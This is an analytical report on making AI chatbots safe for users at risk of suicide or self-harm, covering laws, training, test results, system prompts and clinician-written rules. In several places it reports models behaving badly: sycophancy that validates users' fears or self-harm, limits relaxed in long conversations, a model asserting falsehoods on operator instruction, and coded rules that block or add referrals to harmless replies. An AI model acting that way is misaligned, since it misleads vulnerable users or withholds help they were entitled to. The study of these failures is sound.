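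All of this depends on knowing who is a child. The simplest method is to ask, as Anthropic does when it requires people who open a Claude.ai account to affirm that they are at least 18, but a child can lie. If a user later mentions being younger, Anthropic's classifiers flag the conversation for review, and the company disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Anthropic says it is also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age in conversation. Such a classifier will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults, since adults ask about homework and some teenagers write like adults.

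The new laws push makers to do more than ask users their age. Under SB 1119, a maker must either use the age bracket that the user's operating system or app store supplies, with another state age-check law as the fallback, or give every user the protections meant for children. The second option avoids age checks, but adults would face default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day until the maker knew they were adults.

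New York accepts self-declaration only from users who say they are minors. A maker may not offer the banned features to anyone until it has established by an approved method that the person is not a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the maker. It must normally delete the data immediately. Colorado and Georgia also require "commercially reasonable" age estimation, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

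In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification an ineffective idea carried over from social media and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. This is a fair objection to using age checks as the main protection. But in a crisis, a maker can avoid much of the problem by having the advisor give users of uncertain age the response designed for a child, because concern and a prompt referral also suit an adult.

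### What the law requires

Two state laws with official texts already impose duties on makers in New York and California. Their stricter successors for children start in 2027.

| Law | Starts | Products covered | Protocol | Referral | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship | Yes | Yes | No |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Yes, published | Yes | Yearly, from July 2027 |
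| New York, S9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Almost any conversational AI, for its features with minors | No | No | No |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | The same chatbots as SB 243, for their use by children | Yes, summarised publicly | Yes | Summaries of independent audits |

New York's first law requires providers of AI companions to have a protocol for "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires the protocol to include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service. An earlier bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would also have covered possible physical and financial harm to others, according to BillTrack50, but the enacted protocol does not. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law doesn't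 define an "expression" of self-harm, so each maker has to decide what counts. Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

It is unclear whether that law covers a general-purpose advisor. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a covered system as one designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is not covered. The 2026 law closes most of this gap, because it covers any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, and exempts customer-service and research tools only if they can't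 respond on other topics.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including sustaining a relationship across several conversations. This definition probably covers many general assistants, although it exempts bots that companies use only for customer service or productivity. Anthropic's published protocol closely follows the law's wording and repeats the required warning that the service may not suit some minors, which suggests that the company believes the law applies to Claude.ai.

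SB 243 requires makers to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, to refer users who express thoughts of either to crisis services, and to publish a description of the protocol. From July 2027 makers must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret because a maker could issue more referrals by catching more people in danger or by producing more false alarms, and the report includes no count of misses. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

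SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, adds a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot reaches the public. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, so a list confined to suicide won't satisfy it. When a maker determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line. The maker must also notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, describes a stricter rule than the statute's, reporting that makers will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

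The same law removes SB 243's separate duties towards users the maker knows are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. If the removal takes effect on California's usual start date of 1 January, those duties will end six months before most of their replacements begin. The first independent audits are due by 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt from them until 2032.

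By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require a protocol that detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to help. The laws in Hawaii, New York and California are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Some require the protocol to cover other situations as well. Washington's must cover eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon requires makers to use clinical best practice to decide what else to do for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This duty fits the repeated referrals in the Raine case better than a requirement only to refer users to help.

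Other rules limit how an advisor may present itself. Since July 2026 Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from posing as licensed mental-health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Colorado's 2027 law places similar restrictions on posing as a doctor, dietitian or attorney, so it also affects advice on food and law. The scope of future laws is still in dispute. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products.

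Congress has not enacted an equivalent. The House passed a package of online child-safety measures on 29 June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes a competing Senate measure. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four proposals that conflict with the House package, some of them dealing with chatbots.

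Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's requirement to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system was due to start on 2 August 2026. Neither provision specifically requires a crisis protocol, a referral or a report on suicidal users.

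## Training the model to respond safely, including in long conversations

Once a developer has described good and bad responses to each situation, it can train the model to give the good ones. The model writes almost everything the user reads, so training influences an ordinary answer more than any other step. Developers now do this well for single messages but less well for long conversations.

### Example answers, comparisons and rewards

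A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which includes kind and cruel replies to frightened people, novels, medical textbooks and forum arguments. After this stage, the model might continue a desperate message in any of those styles. Developers then narrow the range using example answers, comparisons between answers, and rewards.

Clinicians can write example answers for training the model. For a message such as "I don't see the point of carrying on", a clinician writes the reply they would want the user to get. Software then adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more likely after similar messages. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, and their work included writing ideal responses and rating the model's responses.

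Examples teach tone well, but experts can't write enough of them to cover everything people say. An example also doesn't show the model what is wrong with a nearly good answer. Comparisons do. The model generates two answers to the same message and a person picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. The usual formula is:

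P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose answer A expresses concern, keeps talking and mentions once that a person is available tonight, while answer B only promises not to bring up helplines. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, it predicts that raters will choose A 82 per cent of the time. If they choose A only 75 per cent of the time, training narrows the gap between the scores from 1.5 to about 1.1. Disagreement among the clinicians who rate the answers therefore weakens the training signal.

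In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many practice messages, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts far from its earlier version. Without this penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates. At Anthropic, in-house experts advise on which behaviour to encourage in sensitive conversations. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is also gathering advice for the company from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

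### Answering the safe part of a request

A model can learn to classify requests as acceptable or unacceptable and refuse the unacceptable ones outright. This keeps dangerous detail from users but also gives them no help, and many requests don't fit clearly into either category. OpenAI's alternative is safe completions, which its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where the model safely can.

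Suppose a user wants to stop an antidepressant this week without telling their doctor. If the model refuses to discuss it, the user may stop anyway. If it complies fully, it might produce a day-by-day schedule without the patient's medical history. A safe completion would explain that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, ask why the user wants to stop, and suggest a pharmacist if the doctor is the obstacle.

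A developer could reward such answers by scoring helpfulness and safety separately, each from 0 to 1, and multiplying the two:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-by-day schedule | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explanation and a pharmacist | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

With these invented scores, the partial answer wins easily, and no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score near zero.

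A model trained to give partial answers may not stop in time. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 2026, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Without a system prompt, it handled 94.67 per cent of harmful single requests safely, compared with 96.34 per cent for Opus 5, and questions about illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap. Many of the failed answers actively discouraged drug use, and Anthropic grades this test strictly. Opus 5 has a milder form of the same problem. In some conversations about reducing harm, Anthropic found its answers longer and more detailed than desirable. These are not OpenAI's models, but any training that rewards partial help has to teach the model where to stop.

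### Test results in 2025

In December 2025 Anthropic published three tests of how its models handled suicide and self-harm. It ran them without the system prompt, so the results mostly reflect training.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Longer conversations | Recovery from a bad start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Opus 4.1 (older) | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

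The figures show the share of responses that were appropriate. In the single-message test, Anthropic also checked for needless refusals, and Opus 4.5 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests. The standard for longer conversations covered the model's manner as well as its content. For instance, the model had to ask clarifying questions and offer resources without being overbearing.

The recovery test used real conversations about mental-health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had sent to Anthropic through its feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of them badly. Using a technique called prefilling, Anthropic gave the new model each conversation as if the model had written the earlier answers itself, then had it continue. The test measures how well a model can change course, not how often its own conversations go wrong. Opus 4.5 did better here than in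 the longer conversations, but the two tests use different material, so the difference does not necessarily mean that a bad start helped.

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly the same on single messages but were 18 points apart in the recovery test. Almost any recent model can respond well to one plainly worded message, so the single-message score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a long, difficult conversation.

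OpenAI's October 2025 results look more dramatic. On more than 1,000 mental-health conversations, the share of compliant answers rose from 27 per cent with the August version of GPT-5 to 92 per cent with the new one. On a similar number of conversations about suicide and self-harm, it rose from 77 to 91 per cent, and on emotional reliance from 50 to 97 per cent. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to draw out bad answers, so the 27 per cent figure does not show how often ChatGPT had been giving compliant answers in ordinary conversations about mental health.

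Failures in responses about suicide and self-harm seem to have fallen by between half and two thirds, though the measures use different baselines. The automated test's failure rate fell by about three fifths, from 23 to 9 per cent. OpenAI estimated a 65 per cent fall in real conversations, and clinicians who rated 630 answers found 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. On another automated measure, which covers expressed intent to self-harm, OpenAI's figures show that failures fell by about half.

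OpenAI explains in its technical notes on the update that language models grade the answers, mainly on whether they contain anything the company's policy disallows. A reply could therefore pass while offering the user little comfort.

### Newer models

The system card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, gives detailed figures on how five models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. To test long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts described an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, played that user. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

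| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | Not on Claude.ai |

All five models were close to perfect with single messages, but each failed at least about a third of the time in long conversations without a system prompt. The ranking of the models in those long conversations means little because the margin of error is 14 points, about what 50 test conversations would produce. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the gap between Fable 5's 58 per cent and Mythos 5's 54 per cent is probably noise.

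Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.5 were tested on different conversations, so their scores of 60 and 86 per cent don't show that Claude got worse. Opus 4.6, which played the user in Fable 5.1's test, came out after the 2025 test of Opus 4.5. Comparing Fable 5.1's scores with and without the system prompt, both in the table, is much safer. The prompt raised the score by 34 points, far more than the margins of error, so this model depends heavily on its written rules in long conversations. Outside developers who build on it without comparable rules get performance closer to the 60 per cent result.

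Anthropic has since followed Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and Fable 5.2, on 9 November. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's mental-health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. OpenAI says it also refuses fewer harmless requests, and the gains extend to serious cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request.

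Outside testing broadly supports the companies' account. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants. It found that newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but were still sometimes weak when the user framed suicide as fiction or roleplay.

### Why safe behaviour weakens in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

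The word "degrade" is slightly misleading, since the model's weights don't change during a conversation. The text it reads before each answer gets longer, which could lead to worse answers for several reasons.

A model tends to continue in the direction of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Anthropic compares prefilling, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply, to steering a ship that is already moving. If the model's twentieth answer agreed slightly too readily that the user's family doesn't care, the twenty-first is likely to build on that agreement, and the user may quote the earlier answer back to the model.

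The safety instructions also make up a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows. A 50-word rule is a twentieth of a 1,000-word conversation and a thousandth of a 50,000-word one. The model can still give that rule full weight, but far more text is influencing it in other directions. Gaps in training may also contribute. A 200-message conversation takes much more work to write and grade than a single exchange, so training material probably contains fewer long conversations, and models are least predictable on input unlike anything they trained on.

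Some of the apparent decline would occur even if the model were equally safe at every turn, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to fail. If each answer has a 99.5 per cent chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 100 answers are all safe is about 61 per cent.

Opus 4.5's scores are compatible with this, since eleven independent answers, each safe 98.6 per cent of the time, would all be safe about 86 per cent of the time. For Fable 5.1, whose answers are each safe 99.3 per cent of the time, it would take about 73 answers to bring the figure down to 60 per cent. Unless the test conversations were that long, something else contributed, perhaps real drift or Anthropic's use of a broader standard for whole conversations than for single answers.

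Some direct evidence of drift comes from Anthropic, whose reviewers read Fable 5.1's test conversations across many subjects. They saw that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. Anthropic says these patterns were not pervasive, but lists the problem as unfinished work.

The obvious remedy is to train and test on long conversations, including ones that have already gone wrong. According to the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI typically tests on very long conversations that contain bad answers from earlier models, which it describes as close to a worst case. In October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The chart OpenAI published with that estimate covers users asking for self-harm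 instructions. Even at message 150, a model needs to both withhold those instructions and keep encouraging the person to talk to somebody, and this test doesn't appear to cover the encouragement.

### Safety summaries

When a user opens a new chat, the model no longer has any information from the earlier conversation. Someone might write on Monday that they can't go on, then start a new chat on Wednesday and ask how to find a new home for their dog. Without Monday's message, nothing indicates that the question may be a sign of suicide risk.

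In May 2026 OpenAI described a feature called safety summaries, which are short factual notes on earlier conversations for use in rare, high-risk situations. They work in four steps:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a note about the part of a conversation that raised a serious concern.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time.
3. The system uses the note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
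4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained to use this context, responds more carefully, for example by calming the situation, withholding a detail or suggesting something safer.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context it might need, and how long the model should consider it. The feature covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it is not a general memory and is not used to personalise answers.

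The announcement gives four gains on deliberately difficult internal tests:

| Setting | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The gains within one conversation probably come from the new training OpenAI announced at the same time, because the model can already read everything the user has said in that conversation. The notes matter most for the second row.

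OpenAI reports these as improvements in safe responses but doesn't give the starting rates. A rise from 40 to 60 per cent is a 50 per cent improvement, and so is a rise from 60 to 90, but the first model would fail four times as often as the second. If the figures are relative increases in the share of safe responses, then before the update at most 67 per cent of responses were safe in the long suicide and self-harm conversations, and at most 72 per cent across several conversations. These were hard cases, so ordinary ones presumably went better, but the earlier model clearly needed a lot of improvement.

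Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, so they are nearly always relevant but less reliable on the facts. OpenAI reasonably calls them generally accurate, but some could still contain serious errors. The average factuality score would be about the same if two thirds of the notes scored 5 and one third scored 3, or if five in six scored 5 and the rest scored 1.

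If a note wrongly records that a user has a plan to kill themselves, when they were describing a character in a novel, ChatGPT may be needlessly cautious with them until the note expires. A note that reduces a clear statement of intent to "felt low" could be worse than no note, because it could make the model less cautious. A maker who builds something similar should publish the share of notes with a serious error as well as the average, and could include the user's own words in each note so the model doesn't rely entirely on a paraphrase.

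The summaries seem to have little downside in ordinary chats, where OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. The law may be a bigger obstacle, since New York's limit on reusing what minors have said about their health could rule out the summaries for teenagers there.

### Warmth and pushback

In AI research, sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them. Training can produce it by accident because people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. The reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning then strengthens it. A sycophantic consumer advisor may praise a reckless investment or agree that there is no point in seeing a doctor.

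In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT at that time might have treated this as playful and reinforced the idea by asking curious questions. OpenAI said it was working on an update that would have ChatGPT explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest first. The user is cheerful and hasn't asked for anything prohibited, so a model that checks only for despair or dangerous requests would miss the problem.

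Anthropic measures sycophancy in several ways, and two of its tests gave very different results. In one, a Claude model played a user across dozens of exchanges and a second model graded the conversation. The three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. In the other, the company again used prefilling with real conversations in which an older Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 per cent.

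Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without selecting those with bad answers, so some may have contained nothing to correct. Opus 4.5's 10 per cent result therefore does not mean that it failed in the other 90 per cent. The company still says the results leave significant room for improvement in all three models.

The models' ranking is more informative than their percentages. Haiku 4.5 scored highest because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks that is probably why it scored lower. Yet Opus 4.5 scored 91 per cent on recovering from bad conversations about suicide. A model's ability to change course apparently depends on the kind of conversation, so a developer who has trained it to recover in one kind still has to check the others.

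Too much warmth can do harm even in an otherwise safe answer. Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. It did this only in answers that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic considers such statements undesirable in any context. A user who reads that their fears are justified may not follow the referral. But a user who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may close the app if they get an argument in reply.

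A model can avoid part of the conflict between warmth and accuracy by responding to the user's feeling and the user's claim separately. "That sounds like an awful night in the hospital" is warm but doesn't endorse any claim about hospitals in general. Graders can also score warmth and accuracy separately, so that a kind answer can't earn a high reward by endorsing something false. The model still has to judge the stakes. It can let an overconfident remark about a novel pass, but it should object when the user is about to stop taking a medicine or put their savings into one company.

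Testers can check whether pressure from a user changes the model's advice about a medicine by keeping the facts of the case the same and varying how strongly the user insists. The model's tone may reasonably change as the user gets more upset, but its advice should stay the same.

### What training can and cannot do

The layers outside the model can block an answer, replace it with a prepared message or display something beside it, but they can't hold a conversation. Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without a wish to die. It also avoided promising that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services. A banner can't do any of this, and a classifier could catch that false promise only if someone had thought to label promises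 of that kind. When a person's distress is too faint for any classifier to detect, the trained model is their only safeguard.

Training can't guarantee that a model will give a particular answer, nor can testing prove that it will never fail. With the Claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded safely to every risky single message in the suicide and self-harm test. Even 1,000 tests without a failure would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 1,000.

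Even a rate that low matters for ChatGPT, where OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in tests of the model's alignment does not establish that it is reliable across settings.

A model may also respond less safely after its next round of training. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave safe answers to 97.88 per cent of risky single messages about disordered eating, compared with 95.69 per cent for Fable 5.1, a drop slightly larger than the margins of error can explain. The failure rate roughly doubled, although Anthropic describes the performance as comparable. A maker should therefore repeat its full set of tests, including long conversations, before moving users to a new model.

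## Writing the rules the model must follow

Shortly before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic's experts noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. The company added instructions against this to the Claude.ai system prompt and reports that they "partially mitigated" the problem. Written rules are the quickest way to correct a model's behaviour, but the model doesn't always follow them.

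### Published policies and system prompts

A behaviour policy is a long public document on how a company's models should act in general. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The company uses the policy in training to decide which answers to reward, so the policy normally affects a conversation only through the model's weights. In October 2025 OpenAI made it more explicit in the Model Spec that the model should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

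Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It ranks human control above capability and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

The system prompt is included at the start of every conversation, so it is the right place for facts that change. For example, Anthropic's prompts instruct Claude to send people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because another well-known helpline has closed. The model's training text may well contain the closed helpline's number many times, but a sentence added to the prompt can override it the same day.

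*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts of its chat products in April 2026. The public text is still incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 could describe detailed rules for ending an abusive conversation that don't appear in its public prompt. According to the model's output, these rules came from extra blocks of instructions for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what Anthropic says. A clinician who reviews the public prompt may therefore be reviewing different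 rules from those a particular user gets.

### Whose instructions come first

A model can receive instructions from its maker, from the company that runs the application and from the user. The Model Spec and Claude's constitution both rank them in roughly that order. Suppose a charity builds a debt advisor on another company's model and writes "Discuss only debt" in the system prompt. If a user asks for answers in Polish, the model should agree, because the request doesn't conflict with the charity's rule. If the user wants help planning a holiday, the model should follow the charity's rule and decline. If the user writes that they can't live with the debt any longer, the maker's policy should override the charity's rule. Under Claude's constitution, the model should point people to emergency help when a life is at risk, even if the application limits it to other subjects.

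Developers can teach a model to rank the system prompt above the user's messages by training it on conversations in which the two conflict. Markers in the text show the model which words came from the system prompt and which from the user, and training rewards answers that follow the higher-ranking instruction. The training data also needs plenty of harmless user requests, or the model may learn to ignore users whenever a system prompt is present. The trained model usually follows this ranking, but much less reliably than a password check would enforce it, because the model has to work out from the text how much authority each instruction has.

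Users can also write text that looks official. In its November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders from the company never loosen its restrictions, so it should treat with caution any message that claims to be from Anthropic and tries to loosen them. This is sensible because the model doesn't have to work out who wrote a reminder, and a forged one that makes it more careful will usually do little harm.

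The ranking can fail in both directions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. It also complied more often than recent models with system prompt instructions to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. The second failure may be more worrying for a consumer advisor, because a company selling supplements could write a prompt that exaggerates their effects, and the user would never see it.

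### The parts of a rule

A usable rule states when it applies, what the model must do, what it must not do, and any exceptions. One rule in the wellbeing section of the Opus 5 prompt has all four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A question about suicide or self-harm in a "factual, research, or other purely informational context" |
| Required action | End with a note that the topic is sensitive and an offer to help find support |
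| Forbidden action | Listing specific resources |
| Exception | The user asks for them |

A student writing an essay on suicide prevention gets a brief offer of help instead of a page of helplines. The rule's trigger is weak because a student who is also in distress may ask the same question. Another Anthropic rule covers some of these cases. When someone mentions distress and asks for information they could use to harm themselves, Claude should withhold it and respond to the distress.

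Other lines are much vaguer. Under one, when a case is unclear, Claude should try to make sure that the person is happy and has a healthy approach. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an answer did that. In its September prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic told Claude not to name a mental-health diagnosis that the person hasn't mentioned. That rule is far easier to check, because a reviewer can search the conversation for the diagnosis and see who raised it.

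A rule can be easy to check and still be bad. The ban on naming diagnoses covers even a casual mention of depression, and some users who describe weeks of low mood would benefit from hearing the word before they see a doctor. Vague rules are also useful because nobody can list every situation in advance. A reasonable approach is to state the general aim, then add a precise rule for each failure testers have seen. Willison compares system prompts to warning signs, from which a reader can guess that somebody once did something foolish, and suggests reading a prompt as a list of things the model used to do.

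Even a rule that looks precise can be read in more than one way. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a crisis. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no such rule, and Anthropic counts it as an improvement that Fable 5.1 more often asks users directly whether they are having suicidal thoughts. Perhaps Anthropic meant to stop Opus 5 from going through a checklist but not from asking one direct question, though the wording allows either reading. A clearer rule would be: "You may ask once whether the person is thinking about suicide. Do not go through a list of questions."

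Older models may also have fewer rules. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes a version from the same day as the Opus 5 prompt, but that version lacks the rule against giving precise diet or exercise figures to someone who shows signs of disordered eating. People who still use Opus 4.6 depend more on its training and on a general instruction not to encourage unhealthy eating.

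### Turning clinical judgement into checkable rules

Companies often bring in clinicians to rate a model's answers after someone else has written the rules. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Irvine, gave clinicians the final say over the rules. The team drafted four checks from published guidelines, then two of its members, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, corrected and finalised them.

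| Check | When it applies | What the reply must do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | Signs of a crisis, or a conversation about self-harm | Include the number 988 or 911 |
| Referral | Moderate or worse distress or impairment, or a crisis | Suggest a licensed medical or mental-health professional |
| Medication | Always | Give no dose or instructions for a medicine it names |
| Non-reinforcement | Self-harm or disordered eating | Give no numeric target and don't affirm the behaviour |

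The trainees separately labelled 94 user messages, and their disagreements revealed gaps in the wording. One question, from a message about self-injury, was whether someone with no wish to die should still get a crisis number. One trainee decided in writing that they should, but that disordered eating alone did not require one. The team added both decisions to the check.

The checks work in three steps:

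1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers factual questions about the user's message and the reply, such as whether the reply suggests seeing a professional. It supplies 15 facts. Ordinary code searches the reply for 988 or 911 to supply the sixteenth.
2. The code applies the four checks to these facts. If the model couldn't determine a fact, the code assumes the more cautious value, so a possible crisis counts as a crisis.
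3. The code passes the reply, adds a line suggesting professional help, or replaces the reply with a prepared message.

The team also used a solver, a program that proves logical statements, to confirm seven properties of the rules. A separate program confirmed that each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts leads to exactly one outcome. These proofs don't show that the facts themselves are correct, so a misread message can still lead to the wrong outcome.

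For comparison, the researchers gave the same Llama model the full text of the rules and asked it to apply them directly. A language model used this way to grade text is called an LLM judge. It is a fair stand-in for a model following a system prompt, since both have to interpret written rules. The judge and the coded rules reached the same outcome on only 104 (35 per cent) of 294 single exchanges, mostly drawn from a public dataset to cover different kinds of message.

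Of the 294 replies, 65 already contained 988 or 911, yet the judge marked 55 of those as lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model, as a factual question, whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, it answered yes for 54. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge didn't get the result of the code's text search. But the model could evidently find the number when asked, and still misapplied a simple rule that depended on it.

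The judge interfered with fewer harmless exchanges than the coded rules did. Trainees labeled 81 exchanges as not breaking the crisis-resource rule, of which the coded rules wrongly flagged 39 and the judge 23. Each method missed two of the 13 exchanges labeled as breaking it. In 50 exchanges that the researchers had picked as harmless, the coded rules blocked 22 replies and the judge blocked four.

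The most useful result for anyone who edits rules came from a test of 500 borderline health questions, most of which should have been safe to answer. The team scored the same replies before and after a revision that added the trainees' decisions and reworded the questions put to the model. The number of blocked replies rose from 30 to 80 (6 to 16 per cent). Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome. The reworded questions caused most of the increase, raising the number of blocks to 74 even under the old rules. A narrower definition of acute distress had left the model undecided in 56 cases, and the code treated all of them as crises.

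The revision did help with its original purpose. The rules found signs of a crisis in 39 per cent of the trainees' messages where the crisis check wasn't relevant, down from 72 per cent. But they caught only 15 of the 18 relevant messages, down from 17. The team could trace each of these effects to a particular fact or rule, which it couldn't do for the judge's errors. Nobody has yet tested whether an outside auditor could use the same records to find and fix mistakes.

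Because the code treated unknown facts cautiously, only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. Another 364 got an extra line suggesting professional help, nearly always because the model couldn't grade the user's distress or impairment. If the code had treated unknown facts as harmless, 471 replies would have passed unchanged and 24 would have been blocked. The trainees saw these effects and kept the cautious setting. That choice is hard to defend for a consumer product, where most answers to questions like these would carry a referral. There is also no evidence that the cautious setting catches crises that a milder one would miss.

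Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for users. They tested only single exchanges and used one model to extract the facts. The trainees disagreed on 52 of the 94 messages, and the more experienced trainee's label was used for those, so the rules partly reflect one person's judgement. The coded checks also took about 14 seconds per exchange, a long wait in a chat, while the judge took four.

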